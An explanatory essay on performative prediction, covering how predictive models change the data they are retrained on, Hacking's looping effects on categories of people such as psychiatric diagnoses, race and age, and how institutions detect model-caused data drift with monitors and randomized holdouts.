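In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, published in 1954. Suppose some voters like to back a winner. If a newspaper forecasts 40 percent for a candidate, she gets 46 percent, and if it forecasts 60 percent, she gets 54. As long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote, some forecast between 40 and 60 percent must come true. For example, if her percentage of the vote is 30 + 0.4 × the forecast, a forecast of 50 percent comes true.

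The argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't give the newspaper a way to find it. It also fails if the vote jumps when the forecast passes a certain point.

### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues adapted this idea to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. Let θ stand for a model, meaning all the numbers that training sets. The distribution map, D, links each model to the data that its use leads to, so D(θ) is the mix of records and outcomes that appears once an institution uses θ. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of model θ on the data that model φ leads to. A model's performative risk is its average error on its own data:

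PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model S is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the data that S leads to:

Risk(S, D(S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(S)) for every θ

An analyst who retrains S on those data has no reason to change it. A model O is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(O, D(O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

An analyst can check stability just by comparing models on the data already in hand, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has ever used. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that this usually makes an optimal model much harder to find.

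A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose a school district assigns all pupils with a certain record the same predicted chance of leaving early, f. Teachers give up on pupils with high predictions, so the share who leave is 0.1 + 0.8f. The district measures error as the squared difference between f and the outcome, which is 1 for a pupil who leaves and 0 for one who graduates.

| Prediction | Share who leave | Average squared error |
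|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

A prediction of 0.5 is stable, because half the pupils then leave. It also has the highest performative risk of any prediction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that earlier work proved that stable models can have the highest possible performative risk. Retraining would lead the district away from better predictions. If the district started at 0, its next predictions would be 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, approaching 0.5.

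The example also shows what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. If the district now predicts 0.5, then on its current records a prediction of 0 would have an error of 0.50, because half the pupils leave. Once the district actually used that prediction, the error would fall to 0.10:

0.10 = 0.50 + (0.10 − 0.50)

The first number on the right is the error on current data, which an analyst can reduce by learning more about the pupils. The term in brackets is the effect of steering, which reduces error by changing the pupils. Here steering towards 0 would help them. But steering towards 1 would reduce the error just as much, and nine in ten pupils would leave school, so an optimal model isn't necessarily good for anyone.

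### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if people respond weakly enough. Their condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The curvature γ is how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one for the current data. The third, κ, is how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error. Retraining converges if

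εκ/γ < 1.

We can picture the error as a bowl with the best model at the bottom. A change in people's behaviour tilts the bowl, which moves the lowest point less if the bowl is steep. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εκ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

The theorem doesn't determine what happens when responses are stronger. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may still settle, but in some cases it doesn't. This is a serious gap because the largest platforms may well strongly influence the people they make predictions about.

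### Signal and feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong influence with a simpler model of how people respond. Suppose a video platform predicts how many hours a week a group of viewers will spend on jazz videos. The viewers would watch α hours even if the platform predicted none. This is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The platform shows more jazz when it predicts more viewing, and this feedback adds β hours of actual viewing for each extra predicted hour. If the platform predicts f hours, average viewing is α + βf.

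When the platform retrains, it looks for the new prediction a that makes the average of

(a − y)² + δa²

as small as possible, where y is a viewer's actual hours. The second term is a penalty on large predictions, which engineers often add to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so 2(a − average y) + 2δa = 0, and a is the average of y divided by 1 + δ. This gives

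next prediction = (α + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

The table starts from a prediction of 0 and uses a signal of 0.4.

| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Next four predictions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.267 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.4, 0.88, 1.46, 2.15 | None |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.27, 0.48, 0.65, 0.79 | 1.33 |

With feedback of 0.5, the prediction partly fulfils itself and settles at twice the signal. With negative feedback it partly defeats itself, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be clear, and the predictions swing above and below their limit. With feedback of 1.2, each increase in the prediction causes a larger increase in viewing, so the predictions run away. (A real week has only 168 hours, so the straight-line response must break down eventually.)

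If the predictions settle, they settle at α / (1 + δ − β), where retraining no longer changes them. Each retraining multiplies their distance from this point by β / (1 + δ), so they converge when β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. This is the 2020 condition, since β / (1 + δ) is the same ratio as εκ/γ in this example. The penalty helps because it increases the curvature of the loss.

The penalty also biases the prediction. In the last row, the platform predicts 1.33 hours, but people watch 0.4 + 1.2 × 1.33, or 2 hours. The prediction is stable but remains a third too low. Hardt shows how to correct for the penalty afterwards, but here the corrected answer is −2 hours, which is impossible. More generally, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that forcing convergence with a larger penalty may eliminate the meaningful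 solutions.

Hardt's main conclusion, which is more optimistic, is that even a weak signal can eventually determine the order in which a model ranks things. Suppose viewing depends 10 percent on a video's quality and 90 percent on the platform's prediction. Video A has a quality of 1 and video B a quality of 0.5, but the platform starts with the reverse, predicting 0.5 for A and 1 for B. After one retraining, the predictions are 0.55 and 0.95. A overtakes B at the seventh retraining, and each prediction gradually approaches the video's quality. With positive feedback above 1, the correct order can still emerge if the platform uses a large enough penalty or rescales all its predictions to the same overall size at each retraining.

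This result requires a signal that the model doesn't affect. Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 10 percent of each new training set comes from an unchanging human source and the rest from the latest model, the gap between the model and the source shrinks by a tenth with each retraining. But people also change how they write because of chatbots, as scientists probably did when they stopped using "delve", so new human text is no longer an unchanging source.

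### A difference that the model created

The ranking can also go wrong if some people respond more than others. Suppose the platform arranges younger viewers' feeds by its predictions but shows older viewers the newest videos first. Both groups have a signal of 0.4. The feedback is 0.5 for the younger group and 0 for the older one, so the predictions settle at 0.8 for the younger group and 0.4 for the older one.

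Both predictions exactly match actual viewing, so an auditor who checked them would find no error in either group and might conclude that young people like jazz twice as much. But the use of the model created the difference that it accurately predicts. If the older group's signal were 0.5, they would like jazz more than the younger group does, yet the model would still correctly predict that they watch less.

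The same thing could happen with loans. A higher interest rate may do little to a borrower with savings, but push another borrower with the same underlying risk into default. A lender that retrained its model on the results would learn that the second borrower was riskier, which would be true at the rate it charges. To find out how much of the difference it had caused, the lender would have to vary the rate, or estimate the feedback by comparing successive versions of the model.

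### Why scale matters

The strength of the feedback depends partly on how many decisions follow the model. Suppose β rises in proportion to a platform's share of viewing, reaching 1.2 if the platform supplies every video people watch. For viewers with the same tastes, a platform with a quarter of all viewing would have a β of 0.3, and its predictions would settle at 0.57 hours. With half of all viewing, β would be 0.6 and the predictions would settle at 1 hour. With all of it, the predictions would keep rising with each retraining.

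Several firms can also reach this point together. Farina and Perdomo describe a 2023 result by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues for firms whose models affect the same people. Each firm has its own ratio εκ/γ, and retraining is guaranteed to converge if the square root of the sum of the squared ratios is below 1. A single firm with a ratio of 0.5 has this guarantee, but four such firms reach exactly 1 and lose it, even though none of them has become more influential.

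In *Performative Power* (2022), Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a way to measure this influence. Take every change that a firm could make to its algorithm, and work out how much each would alter people's data on average. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages:

P = the maximum over actions a of the average over people u of distance(z(u), zₐ(u))

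Here z(u) is a person's current data, and zₐ(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action a. A firm with no performative power can only learn about people as they are, while a firm with a lot may also gain by steering them. In the researchers' economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users can leave. Borrowers can't do this if every lender uses the same score.

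The best measurements come from online search. *Performative Power* uses an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance, a 21 percent increase over the roughly 0.023 clicks that adverts in the second position received.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment without help from the search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results before they saw them. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 searches. Google's top result lost 42 percent of its clicks on average when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved down two. On pages that normally had adverts or shopping boxes, adding these while moving the result down reduced its clicks by 66 percent. The effect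 of position seemed even larger on Bing, but participants did far fewer searches there.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that position caused the clicks, at least among these 80 or so people. The experiment doesn't give a value for β, because nobody retrained a model on the results. But it shows why retraining on clicks is risky, since many clicks that appear to show what people want depend on where the previous version of the model put each link.

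How much traffic a search engine can divert depends on both its market share and its influence over what users click. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, a decision that the EU's highest court upheld in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google might control. Suppose 80 percent of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and Google could divert about 53 percent of them by rearranging the results (four-fifths of the 66 percent in the experiment). Google could then divert 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's search traffic. If Google had only a tenth of the search market, the same rearrangement would divert less than 4 percent.

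### When no single model is stable

Dana's school district has no stable model. It tutors pupils with a score of 50 or more, and tutoring cuts the share of pupils like Dana who leave early from 60 percent to 40. A score of at least 50 therefore leads to a rate of 40 percent, and a lower score to 60 percent, so no score can match its own result. If the district retrains on only the latest year's pupils each time, the score alternates between 60 and 40. The argument from 1954 doesn't help here because the leaving rate changes abruptly at the cutoff.

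Farina and Perdomo show that a different kind of stability is always possible. Suppose the district retrains on all its past records instead of only the latest year's. If every year has the same number of pupils, the scores are 60, 50, 46.7, 50, 48, 50 and 48.6, and they approach 50.

This is a case of a general theorem about online algorithms, which update a model as each new piece of data arrives. An algorithm's regret is the total error of the models it has used, minus the total error of the best single model in hindsight. In a "no-regret" algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the data. Several common training methods have this property. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an institution runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is close to stable, and gets closer the longer the algorithm has run. The proof requires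 a technical limit on the size of errors, but the result holds however people respond, even if their behavior changes abruptly at a cutoff.

This result is very general, but it is weaker than the word "stable" suggests. It means that no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture leads to. The pupils' treatment can still change from year to year. In the district, the score hovers around the cutoff, so one year's pupils get tutors and the next year's usually don't, and Dana's brother could still miss out because of the year he was born.

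Even when a single stable model exists, it may be too hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once the ratio εκ/γ is slightly above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by departing alone. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem remains hard even with squared error and a straight-line response. Hardt's recursion avoids this difficulty because each prediction affects only its own outcome and can take any value, whereas the hard cases have many interacting numbers that must stay within limits. The proof concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that a stable model would be this hard to find for a typical lender.

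### Slow responses

In the basic theory, people respond to a model at once. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the distribution map has no memory, so a model leads to the same data whether it is the first that people have encountered or the tenth. But people's responses to diagnoses and credit scores take time and depend on what happened before. A borrower, for example, may take years to recover from an expensive loan.

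Suppose, in the jazz example with feedback of 0.5, viewing moves only halfway to its new level before each retraining. The first four predictions are then 0.4, 0.5, 0.575 and 0.631. They still approach 0.8, but a platform that looked at only the first few versions could easily underestimate how high they would rise. Farina and Perdomo's theorem also covers responses that depend on the whole history of models. For these responses, it guarantees only that no single model would have done better on the data that appeared, and those data may never stabilize.

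### Learning from a trial group

Institutions often try a model on some people before they use it on everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what institutions can learn from such a trial when both the trial group and the wider population respond to the predictions. For example, a navigation company might test a model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the model predicts and all the other drivers do the opposite, so the model would look accurate until it was released.

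Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much worse a model can do on new people than on the trial group. These limits loosen as more people in the trial change, so helping people trades off against learning from them. For example, an employment office that successfully retrains many of its clients has less reliable data on what happens to people without its help.

The researchers illustrate this with the records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3 percent) had changed in at least one recorded feature. If these changes were responses to a model that assigned job training, then with 95 percent confidence the retrained model's error on new people would exceed its error on the trial group by at most 0.3. This guarantee is loose, since predicting a 50 percent chance for everyone would give an error of only 0.69 on the same measure. Nearly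 all of the 0.3 comes from the 3 percent of people who changed. The calculation is only an illustration, because the records don't contain any real predictions.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the first model, which was trained on data from people before they had responded to any predictions, and using later data to estimate how many people respond. This goes against the common habit of using the newest version. The first model has the best guarantee, but it won't necessarily have the lowest error, and it could become outdated if the economy changed for other reasons.

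### Missing people and fixed labels

Hardt's result holds even if a model changes how often each kind of person appears in the data, as long as no kind disappears completely. Selective labels break this condition when a lender refuses everyone of a certain kind. Retraining then can't correct the lender's mistake, however strong the signal is.

The theory also assumes that the outcome keeps the same meaning. It can describe pupils who change and a model that changes with them, but not a district that stops counting pupils who move to online courses as having left school. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that Hacking's looping effect also arises in machine learning and that their framework doesn't adequately capture it. If psychiatrists widen a diagnosis, the distribution map can represent this only as a change in the patients.

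## When a category holds and when it breaks down

Hacking called classified people "moving targets" and argued that categories of people can't support lasting predictions, because their members keep changing in response to them. If he is right, a lender that retrains its model every year is wrong to assume that its categories still pick out the same sorts of people. His critics have found gaps in this argument, and their objections help to show which of a model's categories are likely to last.

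### Moving targets

Philosophers call a category projectable if what we learn about some of its members lets us predict how others will behave. "Copper" is projectable, because we can test a few samples and predict how well the next piece will conduct electricity. Hacking thought that categories of people were rarely projectable for long. In 1999 he wrote that the targets of the social sciences are "on the move", unlike the "stationary" targets of the natural sciences.

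Things that change can still be predicted. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and physicists can calculate how much lower. Psychologists might likewise add people's reactions to their theories, but people can react to the improved theory too. Suppose researchers discover that pupils give up when a letter calls them "at risk", so the school district rewrites the letter. The finding about the old letter no longer describes pupils who receive the new one. The researchers can study the new letter, but the district may then act on that finding too.

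Hacking wrote that "biologizing human kinds does not thereby make them immune to looping effects". For example, parents who learn that their child's condition is genetic may treat the child differently from parents who blame themselves, and this may change how the child grows up.

The argument is hard to dismiss in this form, but it shows only that people's reactions can make a prediction fail, not that they always will. Economists pointed out in 1954 that forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing a forecast, so that it still comes true.

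### A gap in the argument

Tsou sets out Hacking's reasoning in four steps:

1. People are aware of how others classify them, and change in response.
2. Classifications therefore change the experience and behaviour of the people they cover.
3. Experts must revise the classifications to keep up with these changes.
4. The things that the human sciences classify are therefore inherently unstable.

Tsou accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows, because people's changes may be too few or too varied to upset the criteria. Someone who tests positive for HIV may feel ashamed or stop seeing friends, but this doesn't change the virus, the test that detects it or the drugs that suppress it. Babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited inability to break down part of the protein in food, need a special diet whatever anyone thinks of the label.

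Tsou explains this by arguing that these categories track biological kinds, whose members share properties inside the body, so a treatment that works for one member will probably work for another. We can call whatever keeps a category's members alike its anchor. HIV has a very strong anchor, but it is also an easy case for Tsou. A diagnosis that experts still argue about is a harder test.

### Schizophrenia as a test

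Hacking and Tsou both use schizophrenia as an example. In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann (2018) summarises Hacking's history of the diagnosis. The first doctors to use it emphasised a lack of visible emotion and considered hearing voices a minor symptom that also occurred in other illnesses. Patients therefore had little reason to hide that they heard voices, and many reported it. About thirty years later, doctors made hearing voices a major criterion. The diagnosis then became one people wanted to avoid, so patients stopped mentioning voices and doctors gave the symptom less weight.

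If this is right, the loop ran twice. But patients may have heard voices just as often throughout and changed only what they told their doctors. Doctors also had other reasons to revise the criteria. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association stopped giving special weight to certain kinds of voices because people with other disorders hear them too.

Tsou counts schizophrenia as a biological kind, citing evidence of excess dopamine activity in one brain pathway and of genetic variants linked to subtypes. This is good evidence that biology matters, but it doesn't show that the category's boundaries follow the biology. No blood test or brain scan can diagnose schizophrenia, and drugs that block dopamine also relieve psychosis in people with other diagnoses. The 2013 revision of the DSM dropped the subtypes, such as "paranoid", partly because patients often moved between them. Tsou has shown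 that schizophrenia could remain stable despite feedback, but not that the current definition will.

Even if the disorder is stable, its symptoms may vary with what people expect. *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect* (Vesterinen, 2021) discusses a 2015 study in which Tanya Luhrmann and colleagues interviewed 20 patients in each of the United States, Ghana and India. The Americans described hearing much harsher voices than the other patients did. Vesterinen suggests that expectations attached to the diagnosis are part of the reason. That is plausible, but the three countries also differ in religion, family life and ideas about the mind, and the study can't separate these influences.

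Depression fits a compromise between Hacking's and Tsou's views. A large international study found a common core of symptoms that included sadness, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness. But patients in China more typically complain of headaches and dizziness, while Western patients describe guilt. Tsou accepts that loops may create such local forms around a stable core. A screening model trained on American patients might therefore work in China when it relies on lack of energy, but fail when it relies on guilt.

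### Are people special?

Some critics of Hacking argue that loops also occur outside the human sciences. Muhammad Ali Khalidi gives the example of dogs. People picked out some wolves as tame and bred them until their descendants no longer fitted the category "wolf" and needed new names. Tsou gives the example of marijuana. After governments classified it as an illegal drug, growers moved indoors and bred much stronger plants. Botanists now disagree about whether cannabis is one species or several.

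Biologists can still make good predictions about dogs and cannabis, so looping alone can't make a category useless. Rachel Cooper adds that although only people respond to ideas about themselves, bacteria have a unique response too, to antibiotics. Hacking would need to explain why the first difference matters more.

Allen's partial answer in *Kinds behaving badly* (2018) is that people can fake membership of a category or be wrong about it. Unlike a bacterium, which can't pretend to resist a drug, a person can invent symptoms to get a prescription, hide them to keep a job, or sincerely believe in a disorder they don't have. Whether or not this is a deep philosophical difference, it matters for AI systems because a model given only questionnaire answers can't distinguish false ones from true ones.

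### Capricious kinds

The philosopher Ron Mallon argues that we can make useful predictions about people as long as researchers learn faster than people change. Laimann thinks speed is the wrong test. Within thirty hours, a single bacterium can give rise to a population in which every position in the genome has mutated many times. Biologists can't foresee every mutation, but they can still study bacteria because they understand mutation and natural selection.

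The processes that change people are often harder to understand. Laimann argues that many human categories combine a base and a status. The base of "unemployed" is being without paid work and available for it, and the status is the social position that comes with the label, including the stigma. Studies of unemployed people's health long focused on lost income and routine, which belong to the base. In 2015, O'Donnell and colleagues found evidence that stigma also harms health.

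A status can also differ between places and change for reasons nobody foresaw. Historians can suggest why the 1969 Stonewall riots in New York led to a gay liberation movement, but they can't rerun the riots to test their explanations. Laimann calls categories like these "capricious" because their members behave in ways we wouldn't expect from existing theories.

Prediction is still possible despite this problem, and Laimann accepts that researchers may understand some categories well enough. But the problem is serious for machine learning, because most models learn which records go with which outcomes without learning why. A model might correctly predict that unemployed people will have worse health, but we couldn't use it to work out whether that would still be true if the stigma disappeared.

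### Feedback that holds a category in place

Feedback can also make a category more stable. If the label "criminal" pushes people into more crime, as labelling theory holds, it will predict new offences better than before. In *Looping kinds and social mechanisms*, Kuorikoski and Reijula (2012) explain loops through the ordinary social mechanisms that produce them, and argue that social pressures can help hold a group of traits together, much as biological processes do. Mallon similarly argues that social roles can become so embedded in institutions and surroundings that people can't escape them just by learning that society created them.

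Vesterinen calls feedback congruent when it makes people match their classification and incongruent when it makes them differ from it. He recommends stating the people, place and period that an explanation covers, and what would make it fail. A claim that American patients hear harsh voices partly because of what they expect from the diagnosis should not become a claim about schizophrenia everywhere.

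Laimann warns that stabilising feedback may be worse for knowledge than destabilising feedback. Suppose a society believes that girls are naturally bad at mathematics, teaches them less of it and then finds that they know less. Because the prediction was accurate, the test results give no sign that the explanation was false. When people stop fitting a category, the errors at least give somebody a reason to re-examine it.

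### Race and kidney function

A category can also hold because institutions keep using it, whether or not the people in it respond. Brewer (2025) argues in *Regulatory Kinds* that race works this way. In Brewer's account, a category becomes entrenched when institutions pass it on to one another, treat it as reliable enough to act on, and build it into their forms, databases and software.

One of Brewer's examples is the use of race to estimate kidney function. An equation published in 2009 estimated it from a blood test, then raised the result by 15.9 percent if the patient was Black. The adjustment reflected an average difference between Black participants and others in the original studies, which researchers attributed to muscle mass. Hospitals applied it to everyone they recorded as Black.

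In the United States, patients can start building up time on the kidney transplant waiting list when their result is 20 or lower. A patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would qualify. But if the hospital recorded the patient as Black, the equation multiplied 18 by 1.159 to give 20.9, and the patient had to wait. Laboratory software and medical guidelines included the adjustment, so an individual doctor couldn't easily remove it.

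Brewer explains why the adjustment lasted, but institutions can end such a practice quite quickly. In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race, and laboratories began to switch. From 2023 transplant hospitals had to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had gained waiting-time credit, an average of about two years each. But the racial category survived, because medical research, the census and civil rights law still use it.

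### Age

Maung (2021) argues in *What's my age again?* that age categories loop, even though nobody can change their date of birth. "Older adulthood" usually begins at 65, partly because that was long the normal pension age. Two Japanese medical societies have proposed 75 instead, because people stay healthy for longer, while the World Health Organization has suggested 50 for the poorest parts of Africa. Maung thinks the label itself helps to move the boundary, because people don't want to be called old and so look after themselves and age more slowly.

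The evidence for that last step is weak. Maung cites a study in which people aged 65 to 79 who were most motivated to feel and act young had fewer health problems. The motivation may have kept them healthy, but good health may also have made it easier to feel young. Less smoking and better treatment of high blood pressure explain part of the improvement in older people's health without any looping effect.

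A category can hold for one purpose and fail for another. After the 2017 British general election, many commentators credited Labour's strong result to a surge in turnout among people aged 18 to 24. Researchers later found no evidence of a substantial surge in that group, and pointed to higher turnout among people aged 25 to 44. Many people in their thirties and early forties were still renting and had young children, so they had concerns that commentators hadn't expected at that age. Age groups still sorted people correctly by date of birth, but age no longer indicated the same stage of life.

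### Conditions for breakdown

These cases suggest that whether a category holds depends on how many of its members respond to it, how uniformly they respond, what anchors it, and who can revise it. HIV holds as a category because it has a biological anchor, and race holds because many institutions use it. Multiple personality had a weaker anchor, and its patients and therapists changed in the same direction.

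Tsou is right that experts are more likely to redefine a category when the people in it change uniformly. But a category can stop supporting predictions without uniform change. Suppose a school district labels 100 pupils "at risk", half with low marks and half with good ones. Tutoring keeps 15 of the pupils with low marks in school, while the label discourages 15 of those with good marks, and they leave.

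| Marks | Pupils | Would have left without the label | Left after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Good | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The overall rate hasn't changed, but predicting that pupils with low marks will leave and the others will stay is now right for only 50 pupils (30 + 20), no better than tossing a coin. Before, it would have been right for 80 (45 + 35).

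The next table applies the four questions to AI systems. The last column gives the likely result if the argument so far is right, but nobody has tested these forecasts.

| System | How people respond | Anchor | Who can revise it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online age check | Some evade it, in various ways | Date of birth | Lawmakers set the age, platforms design the check | The category holds, but the check becomes less reliable |
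| Personality test for job applicants | Many give the answers they think an AI wants | Little besides the answers | The employer or test maker | The score stops predicting how people work |
| Credit score | Some become more reliable, others polish their records | Missed payments | The scoring company | "Default" keeps its meaning, but some features lose their value |
| Viewer types in a video feed | Many watch what the feed offers | Viewing that the feed has influenced | The platform | The category sustains itself |

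A category may stay in use long after it has stopped working if the company that owns the model doesn't notice the change or has no reason to act.

### What exactly has changed?

When a category of people breaks down, some of the old data may still be usable. *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds* (Hauswald, 2016) separates loops by whether they affect individuals, categories or kinds. For a trained model, a slightly different division is more useful. As before, x is a person's record and y is the outcome or label the model predicts.

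| What changes | Old training data | Fairness audits |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate, or how common y is | Still usable after a correction | Some measures of fairness change and others don't |
| The link between x and y | Teaches outdated patterns | Errors may rise in one group only |
| The meaning of y | Needs new labels | Comparisons across years mix two definitions |
| The boundary between groups | May still predict y, but can't compare groups | Gaps may shrink, grow or stop meaning anything |

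If only the base rate changes, a school district can correct its old scores without retraining the model. Suppose the share of pupils who leave school early falls from 20 percent to 10 percent, but those who leave have the same kinds of records as before, and so do those who stay. The overall odds of leaving have fallen from 1/4 to 1/9, so the district multiplies each pupil's odds by (1/9) ÷ (1/4), or 4/9. A pupil with a score of 60 percent has odds of 1.5, which become about 0.67, or a score of 40 percent.

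Audits of the same rule may disagree if they measure different things. Suppose the district keeps a rule that flags 70 percent of future leavers and 10 percent of everyone else. At the old base rate of 200 leavers per 1,000 pupils, it flags 140 leavers and 80 others, so 64 percent of the flags are right. At the new rate of 100 leavers per 1,000, it flags 70 leavers and 90 others, so only 44 percent are right. If the base rate falls in just one group, an auditor who checks how often flags are right will find a new gap between the groups, while one who checks what share of leavers and stayers the rule flags will not.

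No single correction works if the link between features and label changes, as when leavers start to look different. The word "delve", for example, became a poor sign of AI-assisted writing even though "AI-assisted" meant the same as before. The old labels were correct when researchers recorded them, but a model trained on them will rely on the wrong words. The change can also affect some groups more than others. If only wealthier applicants can pay for advice on polishing their credit records, a lender will wrongly approve more of them than before, and an audit based on last year's loans would miss this.

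**The meaning of a label can change.** When the criteria for ADHD changed in 2013, some adults newly qualified even though their symptoms were the same. A model trained on equal numbers of such people from before and after the change would learn that they have a 50 percent chance of having ADHD, which is wrong under both definitions. Researchers can apply one definition to everybody only if the records list symptoms and not just the diagnosis. An audit has the same problem if clinics that serve one group adopt the new definition sooner, because the model will seem to miss more cases in that group.

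When people move between groups, outdated records can hide part of the difference between those groups. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of the people who now belong to group A and 40 percent of those who now belong to group B. The groups are equally large, but the records are old, and a fifth of the people listed in each group now belong to the other. The recorded approval rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 56 percent, for group A and 44 percent for group B. The records therefore show a gap of 12 percentage points, while the true gap is 20.

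If half of the people listed in each group belonged to the other, both recorded rates would be 50 percent. The lender would seem fair only because its records no longer separated the two groups. An auditor could recover the real gap by asking people which group they belong to now. But if people no longer recognised the groups, there would be no correct gap to recover.

### Frozen categories

A system can also keep using a category after people have changed how they understand it. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) point out that people can challenge one another's expectations about gender in everyday life, but an algorithm stays the same until its developer updates it. They describe transgender people who use face-analysis software to check whether they look like the gender they identify with. These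 users can change their appearance to suit the software, but they can't change how it distinguishes men from women.

Retraining a model may not fix categories that have broken down, because it usually changes the numbers inside the model but not its list of categories. If a form offers only "male" and "female", another ten years of forms will contain only those two answers. Old categories can also survive in records made for another purpose. American medical billing codes kept a separate entry for Asperger's syndrome long after the psychiatric manual dropped it, so a model trained on bills could keep predicting it.

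Some outdated categories should still be kept. Dong and Wang argue that predicting someone's gender is always somewhat illegitimate, because it restricts people's ability to define their own, but they think it can still validly measure discrimination against women. A recruiter who reads only a first name reacts to the gender the name suggests, so an auditor needs to know what the recruiter would assume, even if the applicant identifies differently. This method works much less well for measuring discrimination against nonbinary people, because a binary label leaves them out.

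Records of an old category can also help repair the harm it caused. To correct transplant waiting times, hospitals had to find the patients whose kidney results the old, race-based equation had raised. Identifying the delayed patients would have been much harder if hospitals had deleted race from their records when they stopped using it in the equation.

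## Detecting data shifts that a model has caused

Companies that rely on predictive models often check for drift with software that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm doesn't show whether people changed because of the model or for some other reason. To find out, a company usually has to vary what the model does or find people it hasn't affected.

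### What ordinary monitors compare

The most direct monitors track how often a model is wrong, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that when outcomes arrive late, monitors track the features or the predictions instead, assuming that a change in either may mean the model is getting worse.

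Other monitors estimate accuracy from how confident a model's predictions are, or track which features influence those predictions most. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) tested such monitors, mostly by adding artificial noise to existing datasets. In some cases the list of influential features stayed the same while the model wrongly flagged far more people from protected groups.

Monitors also make many mistakes. In tests reported in *What Changed?* (2026), a popular monitor called ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 18 percent at its default settings and missed 60 percent of the changes in one standard set of artificial data. Another monitor, DDM, raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tested.

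Even a perfect monitor of this kind couldn't identify the cause of a shift. In Dana's school district, the share of pupils with records like Dana's who left early fell from 60 percent to 40. The tutors may have caused this, or a factory that used to hire sixteen-year-olds may have closed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows with simulated data that changes with different origins can leave different patterns. For example, some lower a model's accuracy without altering the features. Such patterns can help narrow down the cause, but tutoring and a factory closure could leave the same pattern.

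The district's next step should depend on what caused the shift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on drift monitors generally assumes an alarm should lead to retraining. If the model caused the change, retraining may be a mistake. Retraining took the tutor away from Dana's brother, and *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that each update is likely to cause new drift that the institution must then react to.

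### Randomized holdouts

A holdout is a group of people, preferably chosen at random, for whom an institution doesn't use the model. Suppose the school district calculates no scores for a random tenth of its pupils. Among pupils with records like Dana's, 60 percent of the holdout leave early, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The groups were alike at the start, so using the model has cut the rate by 20 percentage points. The next year the factory closes, and the rates fall to 50 and 30 percent. The closure has lowered both rates by 10 points, and the model's effect is still 20 points. Someone tracking only the scored pupils would see the rate fall from 40 to 30 percent but couldn't tell why.

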